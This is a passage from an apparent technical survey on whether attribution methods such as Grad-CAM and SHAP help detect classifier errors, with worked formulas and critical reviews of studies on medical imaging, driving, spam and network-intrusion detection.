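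A similar identity holds for class activation maps, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced for a common type of convolutional network. These networks average each of their final feature maps $A_k$ over its $Z$ cells and pass the averages to a linear layer with weights $w_{kc}$ and biases $b_c$:

$$z_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)$$

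The class activation map applies the same weights to each cell before averaging:

$$M_c(u,v)=\sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v)$$

Adding up this map over all cells gives the double sum in the logit, without the factor $1/Z$. Hence

$$\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v)=Z\,(z_c-b_c)$$

The class logit is the average of the map's values plus a bias. With four cells and a bias of 0.5, a map with values 8, 0, 0, 0 and one with values 2, 2, 2, 2 both give a logit of 8/4 + 0.5 = 2.5. The maps differ only in how the evidence is distributed across the cells.

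*Grad-CAM* (2016) proves that, for such networks, the Grad-CAM weights equal those of the class activation map up to a constant. Grad-CAM then sets negative cells to zero, so the identity no longer holds exactly. A map with values 10, −2, 0, 0 also gives a logit of 2.5, but Grad-CAM keeps a total of 10 instead of 8. Chapagai and colleagues checked on eight X-rays that their convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps matched the positive part of the class activation maps, apart from rounding. The identity does not apply to their other classifier, a vision transformer, because it has no pooling layer of this kind.

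Because of these identities, a detector that receives an unscaled class activation map can recover the logit by adding up the cells. It may then detect errors well above chance without using the location of the evidence. Dividing the map by its total prevents the detector from recovering the logit this way.

Even an attribution summary that is nearly independent of the score may contain no information about errors. Chapagai and colleagues use anatomical enrichment, which measures how strongly attribution concentrates on the chest and does not change when the whole map is rescaled. Enrichment was only weakly correlated with the margin among findings that the classifiers flagged, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.15.

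### Equal scores, different attributions

Attributions can distinguish inputs that have the same output score. Consider the linear model $f(x)=x_1+x_2$ with reference input $(0,0)$. The inputs $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both score 2, but integrated gradients, SHAP and leave-one-out each give the two inputs different attributions. Attribution entropy, which measures how evenly attribution is spread across features, is zero for $(2,0)$ and as high as possible for $(1,1)$.

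| Input | Score | Attributions | Attribution entropy | Errors at the training site | Errors at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 and 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.69 | 10 | 30 |

Confidence has an error-detection AUROC of 0.5 at both sites because all 200 scores are equal. The training site has 160 correct predictions and 40 wrong ones, which make 6,400 pairs. The correct prediction has the higher entropy in 90 × 30 = 2,700 pairs, and 3,000 pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so entropy has an AUROC of 4,200/6,400, or 0.656.

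At the new site the error rates swap, and the same rule (high entropy means a safer prediction) has an AUROC of 0.344, which is worse than guessing. Chapagai and colleagues found a real reversal between hospitals for one of their networks.

The attributions are just as informative at the new site. At both sites they reduce uncertainty about an error by 0.047 bits, from 0.722 to 0.675, because one input has an error rate of 30% and the other 10%. At the new site, the two inputs have swapped rates. A detector refitted with error labels from that site would get back to an AUROC of 0.656, but the swap can't be detected from the attributions alone. Pooling the data from both sites would not help, since each input would then have 40 errors in 200 and entropy would look useless.

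*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) uses the same model to compare whole datasets. In the old data, the first feature lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution in both datasets, but the attributions do not. The paper also points out that if two inputs get different scores, their Shapley values must differ in at least one feature, because of completeness. The method detects changes in a population, but a change in the attributions doesn't show which predictions are wrong, or even that more of them are wrong.

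### SHAP values can be a copy of the input

In the example, the attributions are identical to the inputs, so a detector given $x_1$ and $x_2$ would find the same errors as one given the attributions. Nearly the same is true of every linear model with independent features.

For such a model, with weights $w_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, adding feature $i$ replaces its mean with its actual value. The output changes by $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, whichever features are already present. All the terms that SHAP averages are therefore equal, and

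$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\mu_i),\qquad x_i=\mu_i+\frac{\phi_i}{w_i}\quad\text{if } w_i\neq0$$

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives a full proof of the formula on the left. The formula on the right inverts it. For example, with weights of 2 and −1, means of 1 and 3, and SHAP values of 4 and 1, the input was $x_1=1+4/2=3$ and $x_2=3-1=2$. If all the weights are nonzero, the SHAP values determine the input exactly.

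A detector trained on these SHAP values is a second model of the data. A decision tree, which splits the data on one feature at a time, would make the same splits on the raw columns as on the SHAP values and flag the same predictions. If the detector finds errors that confidence misses, it has learned patterns in the table that the linear classifier did not. That may be useful, but the SHAP step contributed nothing, and replacing the classifier with a more flexible one might be better.

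The formula changes when features are correlated. As *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains, conditioning on one feature then changes the distribution of the others, and this alters how SHAP shares out the contributions. SHAP values can then reveal even a feature that the classifier ignores. Suppose the score is $x_1$ alone, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If SHAP takes the correlation into account, the attributions are

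$$\phi_1=x_1-0.3\,x_2,\qquad \phi_2=0.3\,x_2$$

The attributions still add up to the score, $x_1$. But a detector can recover $x_2$ from them, although $x_2$ has no effect on the classifier's output. If $x_2$ helps predict the true label, the detector can use it to find errors, which will look like evidence that SHAP works.

A nonlinear model's attributions do not always determine the input exactly. An ensemble of decision trees treats all values between two adjacent split points alike, so slightly different inputs can have the same SHAP values. The SHAP values still give the detector no information beyond what the input contains.

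### What the raw-input control tests

A raw-input control is a detector trained on the original input instead of the attributions. It should use the same confidence scores and error labels, and have a similar number of trainable parameters. If adding the raw input to confidence improves detection as much as adding the attributions does, the attributions are unnecessary. If the attributions do better, they probably make the relevant evidence easier to learn.

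The control is easy to build for tables but can be too weak for images. The classifier has learned from tens of thousands of photographs which patterns matter, and its saliency maps reflect some of that learning. A detector trained on raw pixels has only a few dozen errors to learn from, so it could do worse than one trained on saliency maps simply because it lacks the classifier's learned features. A fairer test would also include a detector trained on the classifier's internal representation of the image, which the classifier already computes.

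### Knowledge from outside the classifier

Attribution detectors often use information that was not available to the classifier. This can be an advantage, but the comparison should make its source clear. One source is SHAP's background data, the examples that supply values for absent features. Chapagai and colleagues used 50 random X-rays from the training hospital's test set. In a linear model the background data affect the attributions only through the means $\mu_i$, but changing these means can change a detector's result. For the score $x_1+x_2$ and the input $(2,0)$, background means of 0 and 0 give attributions of 2 and 0, while means of 1 and −1 give 1 and 1. Attribution entropy rises from zero to its maximum, although the input, its score and the total attribution stay the same. The background data provide information about which feature values are typical, and a raw-input control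 could use the same information by measuring each feature's distance from the mean.

Anatomical masks add information from outside the classifier. To compute enrichment, Chapagai and colleagues took the outline of the chest in each X-ray from a separate network that segments lungs and hearts. The classifier learned from lists of findings and never received such outlines. If a detector that uses masks outperforms confidence, the improvement may therefore come from the mask rather than the attribution. One could test this by giving the control the mask too, for example as the share of the image that the chest covers.

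Error labels are the most important addition, because the detector learns from them whether high entropy or enrichment indicates a correct prediction or an error. For a fair comparison, the confidence baseline needs the same labels.

*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) proposes a confidence score that needs only the trained classifier and the input. The method resets features with high attributions to a reference value and measures how often the predicted class stays the same. Any advantage of this score over the classifier's own confidence must come from the classifier's outputs on the altered inputs.

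### Attributions also follow what stands out in the image

The argument so far assumes that attributions reflect what the classifier has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks on data where a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, which made it a useful clue. For a second group, the watermark appeared on half of each, which made it useless, and a third group was trained without watermarks. The first group did rely on the watermark, as their AUROC for telling cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it was no longer associated with dogs.

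The watermarked area received roughly twice the average attribution in all three groups of networks when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. If attributions followed what a network had learned, the watermark should have received much more attribution in the networks that relied on it than in the others. The table shows how much of the variation in the area's relative attribution each factor explained, for networks trained with the watermark as a useful or a useless clue.

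| Method | Watermark present in the test image | Watermark useful in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε version | 70% | 3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, αβ version | 67% | 3% |
| Edge filter, no classifier | 39% | 0% |
| Raw pixel values, no classifier | 51% | 0% |

Clark and colleagues also reversed the coding of brightness, so dark pixels had high values. The pictures were the same and the networks classified them equally well, but for some methods the watermark now lowered the attribution in the area it covered. One reason may be that integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the reference value, so a pixel equal to the reference always gets zero.

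If a detector uses the entropy of a saliency map to find errors, it may partly be measuring how contrast is spread over the photograph. Contrast could still help to find errors if cluttered photographs are harder to classify. But an edge filter measures contrast without a classifier, so its output can serve as an additional control that takes little compute.

The experiment used only one type of convolutional network with default settings, did not test Grad-CAM, and did not measure error detection. The training data also mattered more in one respect. Networks that had never seen the watermark gave it more attribution than the others did, and this difference explained between 3% and 33% of the variation, depending on the method and the comparison. Attributions may therefore respond to unfamiliar features, which could help detect errors if those features cause them. Grad-CAM maps clearly depend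 on the classifier in at least one case. When Chapagai and colleagues replaced the final layer of their convolutional network with random weights, the new maps had an average rank correlation of only 0.03 with the originals.

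## Detectors trained on whole saliency maps or SHAP vectors

One approach is to train a second model on the entire saliency map, or the full list of SHAP values, to predict which of the classifier's answers are wrong. The model is given all the attributions because it's rarely obvious in advance which pixels or columns contain evidence of error, if any do. Researchers have tried this on road images and network traffic. Others have set a threshold on simpler measures of the map or the SHAP values.

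### The procedure

1. Train the classifier and freeze it.
2. Run it on labelled examples that it was not trained on.
3. Compute an attribution for each example, normally for the class the classifier predicted. (An attribution for the true class would be no use, because nobody knows the true class when the detector is in service.)
4. Mark each prediction 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong.
5. Train a second model to estimate this mark from the attribution, with or without the original input and the classifier's probabilities.
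6. Set a threshold on further labelled examples, for instance the score that only 5% of correct predictions exceed.

*Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (Tran, Sander and colleagues, 2025) follows most of these steps for software that recognises attacks in network traffic. The researchers used half of their data to train a neural network that compresses the 1,500 bytes of a data packet into 12 numbers. They used a quarter to train the classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, on those numbers. They then ran the classifier on the last quarter and took its right and wrong predictions as examples for the detector. They trained the detector on 80% of the examples they kept and tested it on the other 20%.

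### Too few errors

Researchers have found several ways to cope with the shortage of errors to learn from, and each has a cost.

One way to get more errors for training a detector is to use a worse classifier, such as a half-trained network. But that network may fail on easy cases that the finished one handles well, so a detector trained on its errors may not learn to recognize the finished network's errors.

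Another approach is to discard most of the correct predictions, so that the detector cannot do well in training by calling everything correct. Tran and colleagues kept five correct predictions for every wrong one. This adds no new errors to learn from, and it makes the detector overestimate the chance of an error. If 3% of a classifier's predictions are wrong, a five-to-one ratio means keeping about 15% of the correct ones. When the detector then outputs a 50% chance of error, the real chance is about 13%.

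Discarding correct predictions also inflates precision. At one threshold, a detector that Tran and colleagues built from SHAP values caught 54% of errors and flagged 5% of correct predictions. With five correct predictions per error, 68% of the predictions it flags are errors. At a 3% error rate, close to their classifier's in a separate test, only 25% would be.

A third approach is to train the detector only on attributions from correct predictions, which are plentiful, and flag any attribution that looks different. This works only if errors have unusual attributions. If the classifier mistakes a wolf for a dog because of its ears and muzzle, the saliency map may look just like the map for a correctly classified dog.

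### Maps that explain different answers

Attributions for the predicted class explain a different score depending on which class the model predicts. Suppose the word "free" adds 1 to a filter's score for spam and so subtracts 1 from its score for legitimate mail. The attribution of "free" is then 1 in messages the filter classifies as spam and −1 in messages it classifies as legitimate. The sign may therefore help a detector only because it reveals the predicted class, which a confidence baseline could use directly.

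Training a separate detector for each predicted class avoids the problem but leaves each detector with fewer errors to learn from. The 76 errors available to Gogulapati's detectors would average fewer than eight per class across the ten classes. A single detector can instead receive the predicted class as an extra input, or attributions for every class. In each case, the confidence baseline should get the same treatment, such as its own threshold for each class.

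### Predicting steering errors

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a network on whole saliency maps to predict the errors of PilotNet, a network that steers a car using images from a front camera. PilotNet is a regression model that outputs a steering angle, so it has no softmax probability or class margin to compare the detector with.

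Mohseni and colleagues trained PilotNet on 54,000 greyscale images and made the saliency maps with VisualBackProp, a method that combines the averaged feature maps of successive layers. The detector had the same design as PilotNet and learned to predict, from each map, the difference between PilotNet's steering angle and the recorded one. To get enough errors, they undertrained the PilotNet used to make the maps. They also had to initialize the detector with PilotNet's filters to get it to train, perhaps because the maps contain less information than the original images.

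They counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe and measured how many unsafe cases the detector caught. For comparison, they trained a second detector on the camera images.

| Steering angle | Unsafe cases caught from saliency maps | Unsafe cases caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The second detector is a raw-input control, which few studies in this field include. The detector with saliency maps did much better than the control on gentle turns but no better on the sharpest ones. Mohseni and colleagues give no false-alarm rates, though. A detector that flagged 42% of all frames at random would also catch about 42% of the unsafe ones, so the detector with saliency maps may have caught more partly because it raised more alarms. Its estimates of the steering error were also more accurate on average,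 which suggests that the maps did help.

Attribution may not be why the detector did well. VisualBackProp summarises the activity inside PilotNet, and a detector trained directly on that activity might have done just as well. If a detector can predict the size and direction of the error, it could also correct the steering, which would be more useful than an alarm.

The study has no confidence baseline, although regression models can have one, such as how much the angles predicted by several separately trained steering networks differ. The predicted angle itself is an even simpler baseline, since PilotNet made larger errors on sharper turns. Reporting results by steering range removes some of that effect, but how much the detector improves on a confidence baseline, if at all, remains unknown.

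### Monitoring a car by its saliency maps

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, also used a steering network, but their detector learns only from normal driving. Their saliency maps, which they call attention maps, come from SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradients over 20 noisy copies of each image. They reduce each map to a single score in one of three ways. For a map with $P$ values $h_{t,p}$ at time $t$, the first two scores are the average attribution and its change since the previous frame:

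$$\bar h_t=\frac1P\sum_p h_{t,p},\qquad \frac1P\sum_p\big(h_{t,p}-h_{t-1,p}\big)=\bar h_t-\bar h_{t-1}$$

The third score uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each map (here to two numbers) and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained on maps from normal driving, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar maps poorly, and a large reconstruction error is a warning sign.

The detector takes the highest score (or, in a weaker version, the mean) within each second of driving. It raises an alarm if this value exceeds a threshold, set so that about 5% of normal driving would exceed it. Stocco and colleagues tested the detector on 349 occasions when a simulated car left the track. About a third happened in bad weather or poor light. The rest involved faulty versions of the steering network, with defects such as wrongly labelled training data.

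The only baseline was SelfOracle, an earlier detector that applies the same kind of autoencoder to the camera images, so it serves as a raw-input control for the third score. The table gives the share of failures caught, followed by precision, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Cause of failure | Average attribution | Change in attribution | Map reconstruction | SelfOracle |
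|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and light | 90%, 39% | 100%, 30% | 89%, 27% | 87%, 23% |
| Milder weather | 78%, 44% | 96%, 34% | 98%, 34% | 98%, 23% |
| Faulty networks | 100%, 82% | 100%, 69% | 100%, 69% | 74%, 48% |

In bad weather, rebuilding the maps caught about as many failures as rebuilding the camera images, with somewhat better precision. Rebuilding the maps had a large advantage on faulty networks, which makes sense because those cars drove in ordinary sunshine and SelfOracle uses only the images. In one example, SelfOracle reacted only after the car had left the road and the view had changed.

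However, Stocco and colleagues set the thresholds using the healthy steering network. The maps may therefore have shown that a different, faulty network was driving, without showing which of its decisions were wrong. A frozen classifier doesn't change, so the weather results, where the advantage is small, are more relevant to detecting its misclassifications.

The first two scores also use only the total amount of attribution, so neither changes if attribution moves from the road to the sky and the total stays the same. Yet they did about as well as the autoencoder, which can use the layout of the map, so these results don't show that the location of attribution helps to predict failures.

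Stocco and colleagues summarise the results with $F_3$, a measure that combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and gives more weight to recall:

$$F_3=\frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

The average $F_3$ was 57% for SelfOracle and 85% for the best saliency scores, a relative improvement of 49%. But SelfOracle's average includes an $F_3$ of only 33% for extreme weather, where its precision of 23% and recall of 87% would give about 68%. Averaging $F_3$ over separate runs could explain some of the difference, but the other $F_3$ values in the table are within about seven points of those calculated from precision and recall. With 68% for extreme weather, SelfOracle's average would be about 69%, and the improvement would fall to about 24%.

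As with PilotNet, there was no softmax probability or margin, and Stocco and colleagues left comparisons with other confidence estimates from inside the network to future work. One such comparison would have needed almost no extra computation, because SmoothGrad already runs the network on 20 noisy copies of each image, and the spread of the 20 steering angles could have served as a confidence baseline.

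### Thresholds on attention to skin lesions

In *Safer Skin Lesion Classification with Global Class Activation Probability Map Evaluation*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) compute a Grad-CAM map for each of three diagnoses and assign every pixel to the diagnosis with the strongest activation there. This avoids relying on the predicted class's map alone, which can look convincing even when the diagnosis is wrong.

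Paxton and colleagues then use an outline of the lesion to measure what share of the lesion, and what share of the surrounding skin, the highlighted region covers. They set a normal range for these measures during development and flag predictions whose measures fall outside it. Predictions within the range were right about 80% of the time for a convolutional network, and about 70% for a vision transformer on the older of two datasets. Outside the range, accuracy was about 30%.

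Predictions within the range were also more accurate than those with a probability of at least 50%. But the 50% cut-off is a weak baseline. With three classes, the top probability is always at least 33%, so this cut-off removes only the least certain predictions. A stricter one would probably raise accuracy. A fair comparison would use the cut-off that accepts as many predictions as the normal range does.

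They also trained a second-stage classifier on the diagnosis probabilities and the two measures together. The table shows its results on slightly blurred images, next to the correlation between lesion coverage and the accuracy of the original diagnosis.

| Network and dataset | Correlation of coverage with accuracy | Errors caught | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ISIC 2017 | 0.48 | 80% | 9% |
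| Vision transformer, ISIC 2017 | 0.35 | 68% | 10% |
| Convolutional network, ISIC 2019 | 0.69 | 85% | 6% |
| Vision transformer, ISIC 2019 | −0.12 | 89% | 4% |

The second stage did best where coverage had almost no correlation with accuracy. There, the probabilities probably accounted for most of its performance, although a correlation can miss more complicated patterns. A second stage trained on the probabilities alone would settle this, but Paxton and colleagues didn't report one, so the gain over using confidence alone is unknown. The study has no raw-input control either. The detector also uses lesion outlines, which for the 2019 images came from a separate segmentation network, and any benefit might come from them.

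### Topic profiles of spam messages

In *X-MAP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used SHAP values to find errors made by spam and phishing filters. Their data are text messages and emails, but the filters receive each message as a row of 10,000 word and phrase frequencies and 17 other numerical features, such as the number of digits.

X-MAP first separates the SHAP values that support "spam" from those that support "legitimate" and keeps the 200 highest-ranked features on each side. It then groups these features into ten topics, putting together features whose SHAP values tend to be high in the same messages. For each message, it adds up the SHAP values within each topic and divides by the total to get the share $p_m$ of topic $m$. It averages these shares over correctly classified spam to get the normal profile for spam, and legitimate messages have their own profile.

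The error score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a message's shares $p$ and the normal profile $q$ for the predicted class:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_m p_m\ln\frac{p_m}{r_m}+\frac12\sum_m q_m\ln\frac{q_m}{r_m},\qquad r_m=\frac{p_m+q_m}{2}$$

For example, suppose there are only two topics, prizes and web links, and the normal spam profile is 0.8 and 0.2. A message with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 has a divergence of 0.007. One with shares of 0.2 and 0.8 has a divergence of 0.193, so X-MAP would score it as much more likely to be misclassified.

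Because X-MAP divides by the total, its score doesn't simply repeat the filter's output and might add information. With logistic regression as the filter, the average divergence was 0.21 for correctly flagged spam and 0.55 for legitimate messages flagged as spam.

Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 0.98 for X-MAP. On text messages, they compared it with DOCTOR, ODIN and relative uncertainty, which use only the filter's probabilities. With two classes, these three detectors are equivalent to using the softmax probability or margin, so they gave identical results, as expected. For X-MAP, each row of the table shows the best of eight versions.

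| Filter | Prediction | Best version of X-MAP | Probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Spam | 0.976 | 0.937 |
| Logistic regression | Legitimate | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Support vector machine | Spam | 0.957 | 0.973 |
| Support vector machine | Legitimate | 0.803 | 0.903 |
| Naive Bayes | Spam | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| Naive Bayes | Legitimate | 0.728 | 0.864 |

The 0.98 is rounded from the 0.976 in the first row, the only row where X-MAP scored highest. The highest AUROC in the table, 0.982, came from the probabilities. The comparison is also biased towards X-MAP, because choosing the best of eight versions on the test data tends to overstate how well a method will do on new messages.

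These figures compare X-MAP with confidence, so they don't measure the gain from combining the two. Zhang and colleagues come closer to measuring it in another experiment, where X-MAP reviews the messages that a confidence baseline has flagged. The baseline's threshold catches 95% of errors but causes many false alarms. X-MAP then clears messages whose topics look normal.

With logistic regression and the original topic shares, X-MAP cleared 903 of about 957 false alarms, but it also cleared 78 of about 506 real errors, which reduced the share of all errors caught from 95% to about 80%. X-MAP cleared the largest share of false alarms, 97%, with naive Bayes, but it also cleared 192 of about 281 real errors, so the share of all errors caught fell to about 30%.

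A higher confidence threshold would also remove false alarms and let more errors through. Measuring the gain from X-MAP therefore requires comparing its remaining false alarms with those of confidence alone at the same detection rate, but Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison. The result for logistic regression is promising, since only about 54 false alarms remained. But SHAP values for logistic regression are rescaled and shifted versions of the inputs, so topic profiles built from the word frequencies might do equally well. Zhang and colleagues don't test this.

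### Using SHAP to explain errors in tables

Many studies of tabular data use SHAP to understand errors once the true labels are known. For example, *XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset* (2026) looks for the features behind an XGBoost model's mistakes. *An Explainable Ensemble-based Intrusion Detection System for Software-Defined Vehicle Ad-hoc Networks* (2023) examines an error in which a classifier mistook 1,549 cases of harmless traffic for one type of attack. It attributes confusion between harmless traffic and attacks to overlapping SHAP values.

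This kind of overlap can explain an error and still make it hard to detect. If an error has the same SHAP values as a correct prediction of the same class, a detector that uses only SHAP values cannot tell them apart. *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* (2024), which concerns a form of dialysis, found that the ten most important features were largely the same for correct and incorrect predictions. However, rankings of average importance can hide differences between individual patients that a detector might still be able to use. None of these analyses tests a detector against softmax probability, margin or the raw inputs.

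Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues, working with the bank BGL BNP Paribas, proposed a more direct use of SHAP. Human analysts check the alarms a model raises, and SHAP explanations help them recognise false ones. The proposal is to automate some of this work by using the explanations to filter out false alarms before they reach the analysts. The confidence baseline for such a filter is to raise the alarm threshold until the same number of alarms remain, and count how many real cases are lost.

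### Preterm infants

In *Context-dependent Explainability and Contestability for Trustworthy Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Güzey, Uçar and colleagues (2022) wanted doctors to be able to identify a model's mistakes themselves. They studied 48 preterm infants, 24 healthy and 24 with sepsis or a serious bowel disease. A random forest and a support vector machine predicted illness from features such as weight, heart rate and blood oxygen.

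The team first tried standard explanations of individual predictions, but its clinicians recommended a different approach. For each infant, the method finds the ten most similar infants by gestational age, age since birth, weight and sex. It plots them by similarity and by one important measurement, such as how closely heart rate and blood oxygen move together, and colours each point to show whether the infant was healthy or ill. The researchers then drew a line by hand that roughly separates the two groups. If the model calls an infant ill but the infant falls on the healthy side, a doctor has reason to question the prediction.

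They demonstrated this on three randomly chosen infants. Both models were wrong about the first and right about the second, and only the support vector machine was wrong about the third. The plots indicated the correct diagnosis for all three.

Güzey and colleagues reported no numerical detection performance because they considered such figures heavily dependent on the dataset. They wanted doctors to make the final decision after looking at similar patients. Any figure would also have been very uncertain because there were so few infants. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 14 infants, of whom the random forest misclassified two and the support vector machine three.

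The study therefore gives no evidence about how often the method finds errors or raises false alarms, and it doesn't compare the method with softmax probability or margin. It also can't show whether attributions help, because it trains no detector and uses no attributions for individual infants. In effect, the plots provide a second diagnosis based on the raw data and the known outcomes of similar patients. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier could do something similar automatically, and its disagreements with the original model would be easy to count.

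### A second-stage test on network traffic

Tran and colleagues provide the most direct test of SHAP values in a trained second-stage detector. They used two network traffic datasets, one general (CIC-IDS-2017) and one from internet-connected devices (ACI-IoT-2023). The inputs in the table are the 12 compressed numbers that the classifier receives, and the SHAP values are attributions to those numbers. "Caught" is the share of errors detected when 5% of correct predictions are wrongly flagged.

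| Information in the detector | CIC-IDS-2017 AUROC | Caught | ACI-IoT-2023 AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between probabilities only | 0.895 | 40.1% | 0.911 | 52.9% |
| Inputs, all probabilities and margin | 0.923 | 50.9% | 0.924 | 55.9% |
| Inputs, all probabilities and information gain | 0.923 | 51.6% | 0.926 | 58.8% |
| Inputs and SHAP values | 0.925 | 53.6% | 0.924 | 55.9% |

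The SHAP detector's AUROC is higher than that of the margin alone, by 0.030 on the first dataset and 0.013 on the second. A detector that uses probabilities instead of SHAP values achieves nearly all of this gain, with an AUROC 0.002 lower than the SHAP detector's on the first dataset and equal to it on the second.

The SHAP detector still catches 2.7 percentage points more errors on the first dataset, but judging by the row with information gain, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in training. Information gain measures how useful each feature was when the classifier built its trees. It is the same for every packet, so it can't help distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. The margin is the difference between the top two probabilities, so it adds nothing to the full list. The second and third detectors therefore have the same useful information, yet on the second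 dataset one catches 2.9 points more errors than the other.

Tran and colleagues didn't test a detector that combines inputs, probabilities and SHAP values, so the gain from adding SHAP to confidence is unknown. They also didn't include a control detector trained on the inputs alone. It might match all three second-stage detectors, which would mean that the SHAP values and probabilities add little.

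The SHAP detector was better than the two detectors that used probabilities at recognising a type of attack that the researchers had removed from the training data. On the second dataset, it separated this attack from familiar traffic with an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.921 for the other two. A classifier has no correct label for an attack it has never seen, so all its predictions for that attack are errors. Perhaps SHAP values are more sensitive than probabilities to unfamiliar traffic. But the classifier may also have been confident about the new attack, which would have made its probabilities misleading. In that case, a detector that used only the inputs might have done as well as the SHAP detector.

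## Entropy, concentration and size of an attribution as error scores

A detector that learns from whole saliency maps needs many labelled errors, but a good classifier makes only a few dozen. Some researchers therefore reduce each map to one number, such as how evenly the attribution is spread, and flag predictions for which that number is unusually high or low. They then only have to decide which direction indicates an error and where to put the threshold. If they already know the direction, they can rank predictions without any error labels. The topic divergence of Zhang and colleagues is a score of this kind, although it needs correctly classified messages to build its normal profiles.

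If a score's direction is unknown, a small set of errors is usually enough to find it. With 1,000 predictions of which 76 are wrong, as in Gogulapati's study, an uninformative score would have an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time, so one could infer the direction from an AUROC of 0.65 or 0.35 on those predictions.

### Four summary measures

Attribution entropy first turns the attributions into shares $q_i$ of the total, ignoring their signs:

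$$q_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|},\qquad H=-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i$$

If four features have attribution shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first contributes $-0.7\ln 0.7=0.25$ to the entropy and the other three contribute 0.23 each, for a total of 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be $\ln 4=1.39$ if the attribution were spread evenly and 0 if one feature had all of it.

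The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, runs in the opposite direction. With $n$ shares sorted from smallest to largest,

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,q_{(i)}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when attribution is spread evenly and approaches 1 when one feature out of many has all of it. The interquartile range is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the attributions, and ML-LOO uses it to detect adversarial inputs. Another measure is the share of attribution inside a chosen region, such as a lesion. Chapagai and colleagues divide this share by the fraction of the image that the region covers, and call the result anatomical enrichment.

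In the table, the region is the first feature alone.

| Attributions | Entropy | Gini coefficient | Interquartile range | Share in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The second and third rows differ only in where the attribution lies, and only the share of attribution inside the region distinguishes them. But computing this share requires an outline of the region, which a person or another network has to provide.

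The interquartile range has two weaknesses. It ignores the extremes, so a map of 100 pixels in which one pixel has all the attribution gets 0, the same as a perfectly even map. It also doubles when every attribution doubles, so it can partly duplicate information already in the classifier's score. The other three measures depend only on proportions.

### Choices that change the number

Entropy is computed from nonnegative shares, so one has to choose how to handle negative attributions. Suppose a map has attributions 4, −3, −3 and 0. With absolute values, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and the entropy is 1.09, which makes this map more scattered than one with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If one instead drops the negative attributions, as Grad-CAM does, only the first feature remains and the entropy is 0, which makes this map the less scattered of the two.

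Entropy also depends on the attribution map's resolution. Enlarging the 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 map so that each value fills four pixels adds $\ln 4$ to the entropy, which rises from 0.94 to 2.33. Subtracting the entropy from its maximum corrects for this, since the difference is 0.45 at both resolutions. Dividing the entropy by its maximum does not, since the ratio rises from 0.68 to 0.84.

A third choice is which output to explain. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a network altered to add the same quantity $t(x)$, computed from the image, to every logit. The softmax probabilities stay the same, but the gradients of the logits change:

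$$\frac{\partial(z_c+t)}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}+\frac{\partial t}{\partial x_i}$$

In the demonstration, Grad-CAM maps of the tampered network's logits highlight the upper left of the picture wherever the object is, while maps of its probabilities are the same as before the tampering. An effect this large took deliberate changes, but ordinary training does not directly control $t$ either, because it depends only on the probabilities. Two networks with identical output probabilities could therefore have different attribution entropies.

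*You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026) compares 450 training runs on ImageNet and finds that average gradient entropy on the 50,000 validation images falls as training gets longer. An entropy threshold that suits one version of a classifier may therefore flag too many or too few predictions after retraining.

### Scattered evidence or a misleading detail

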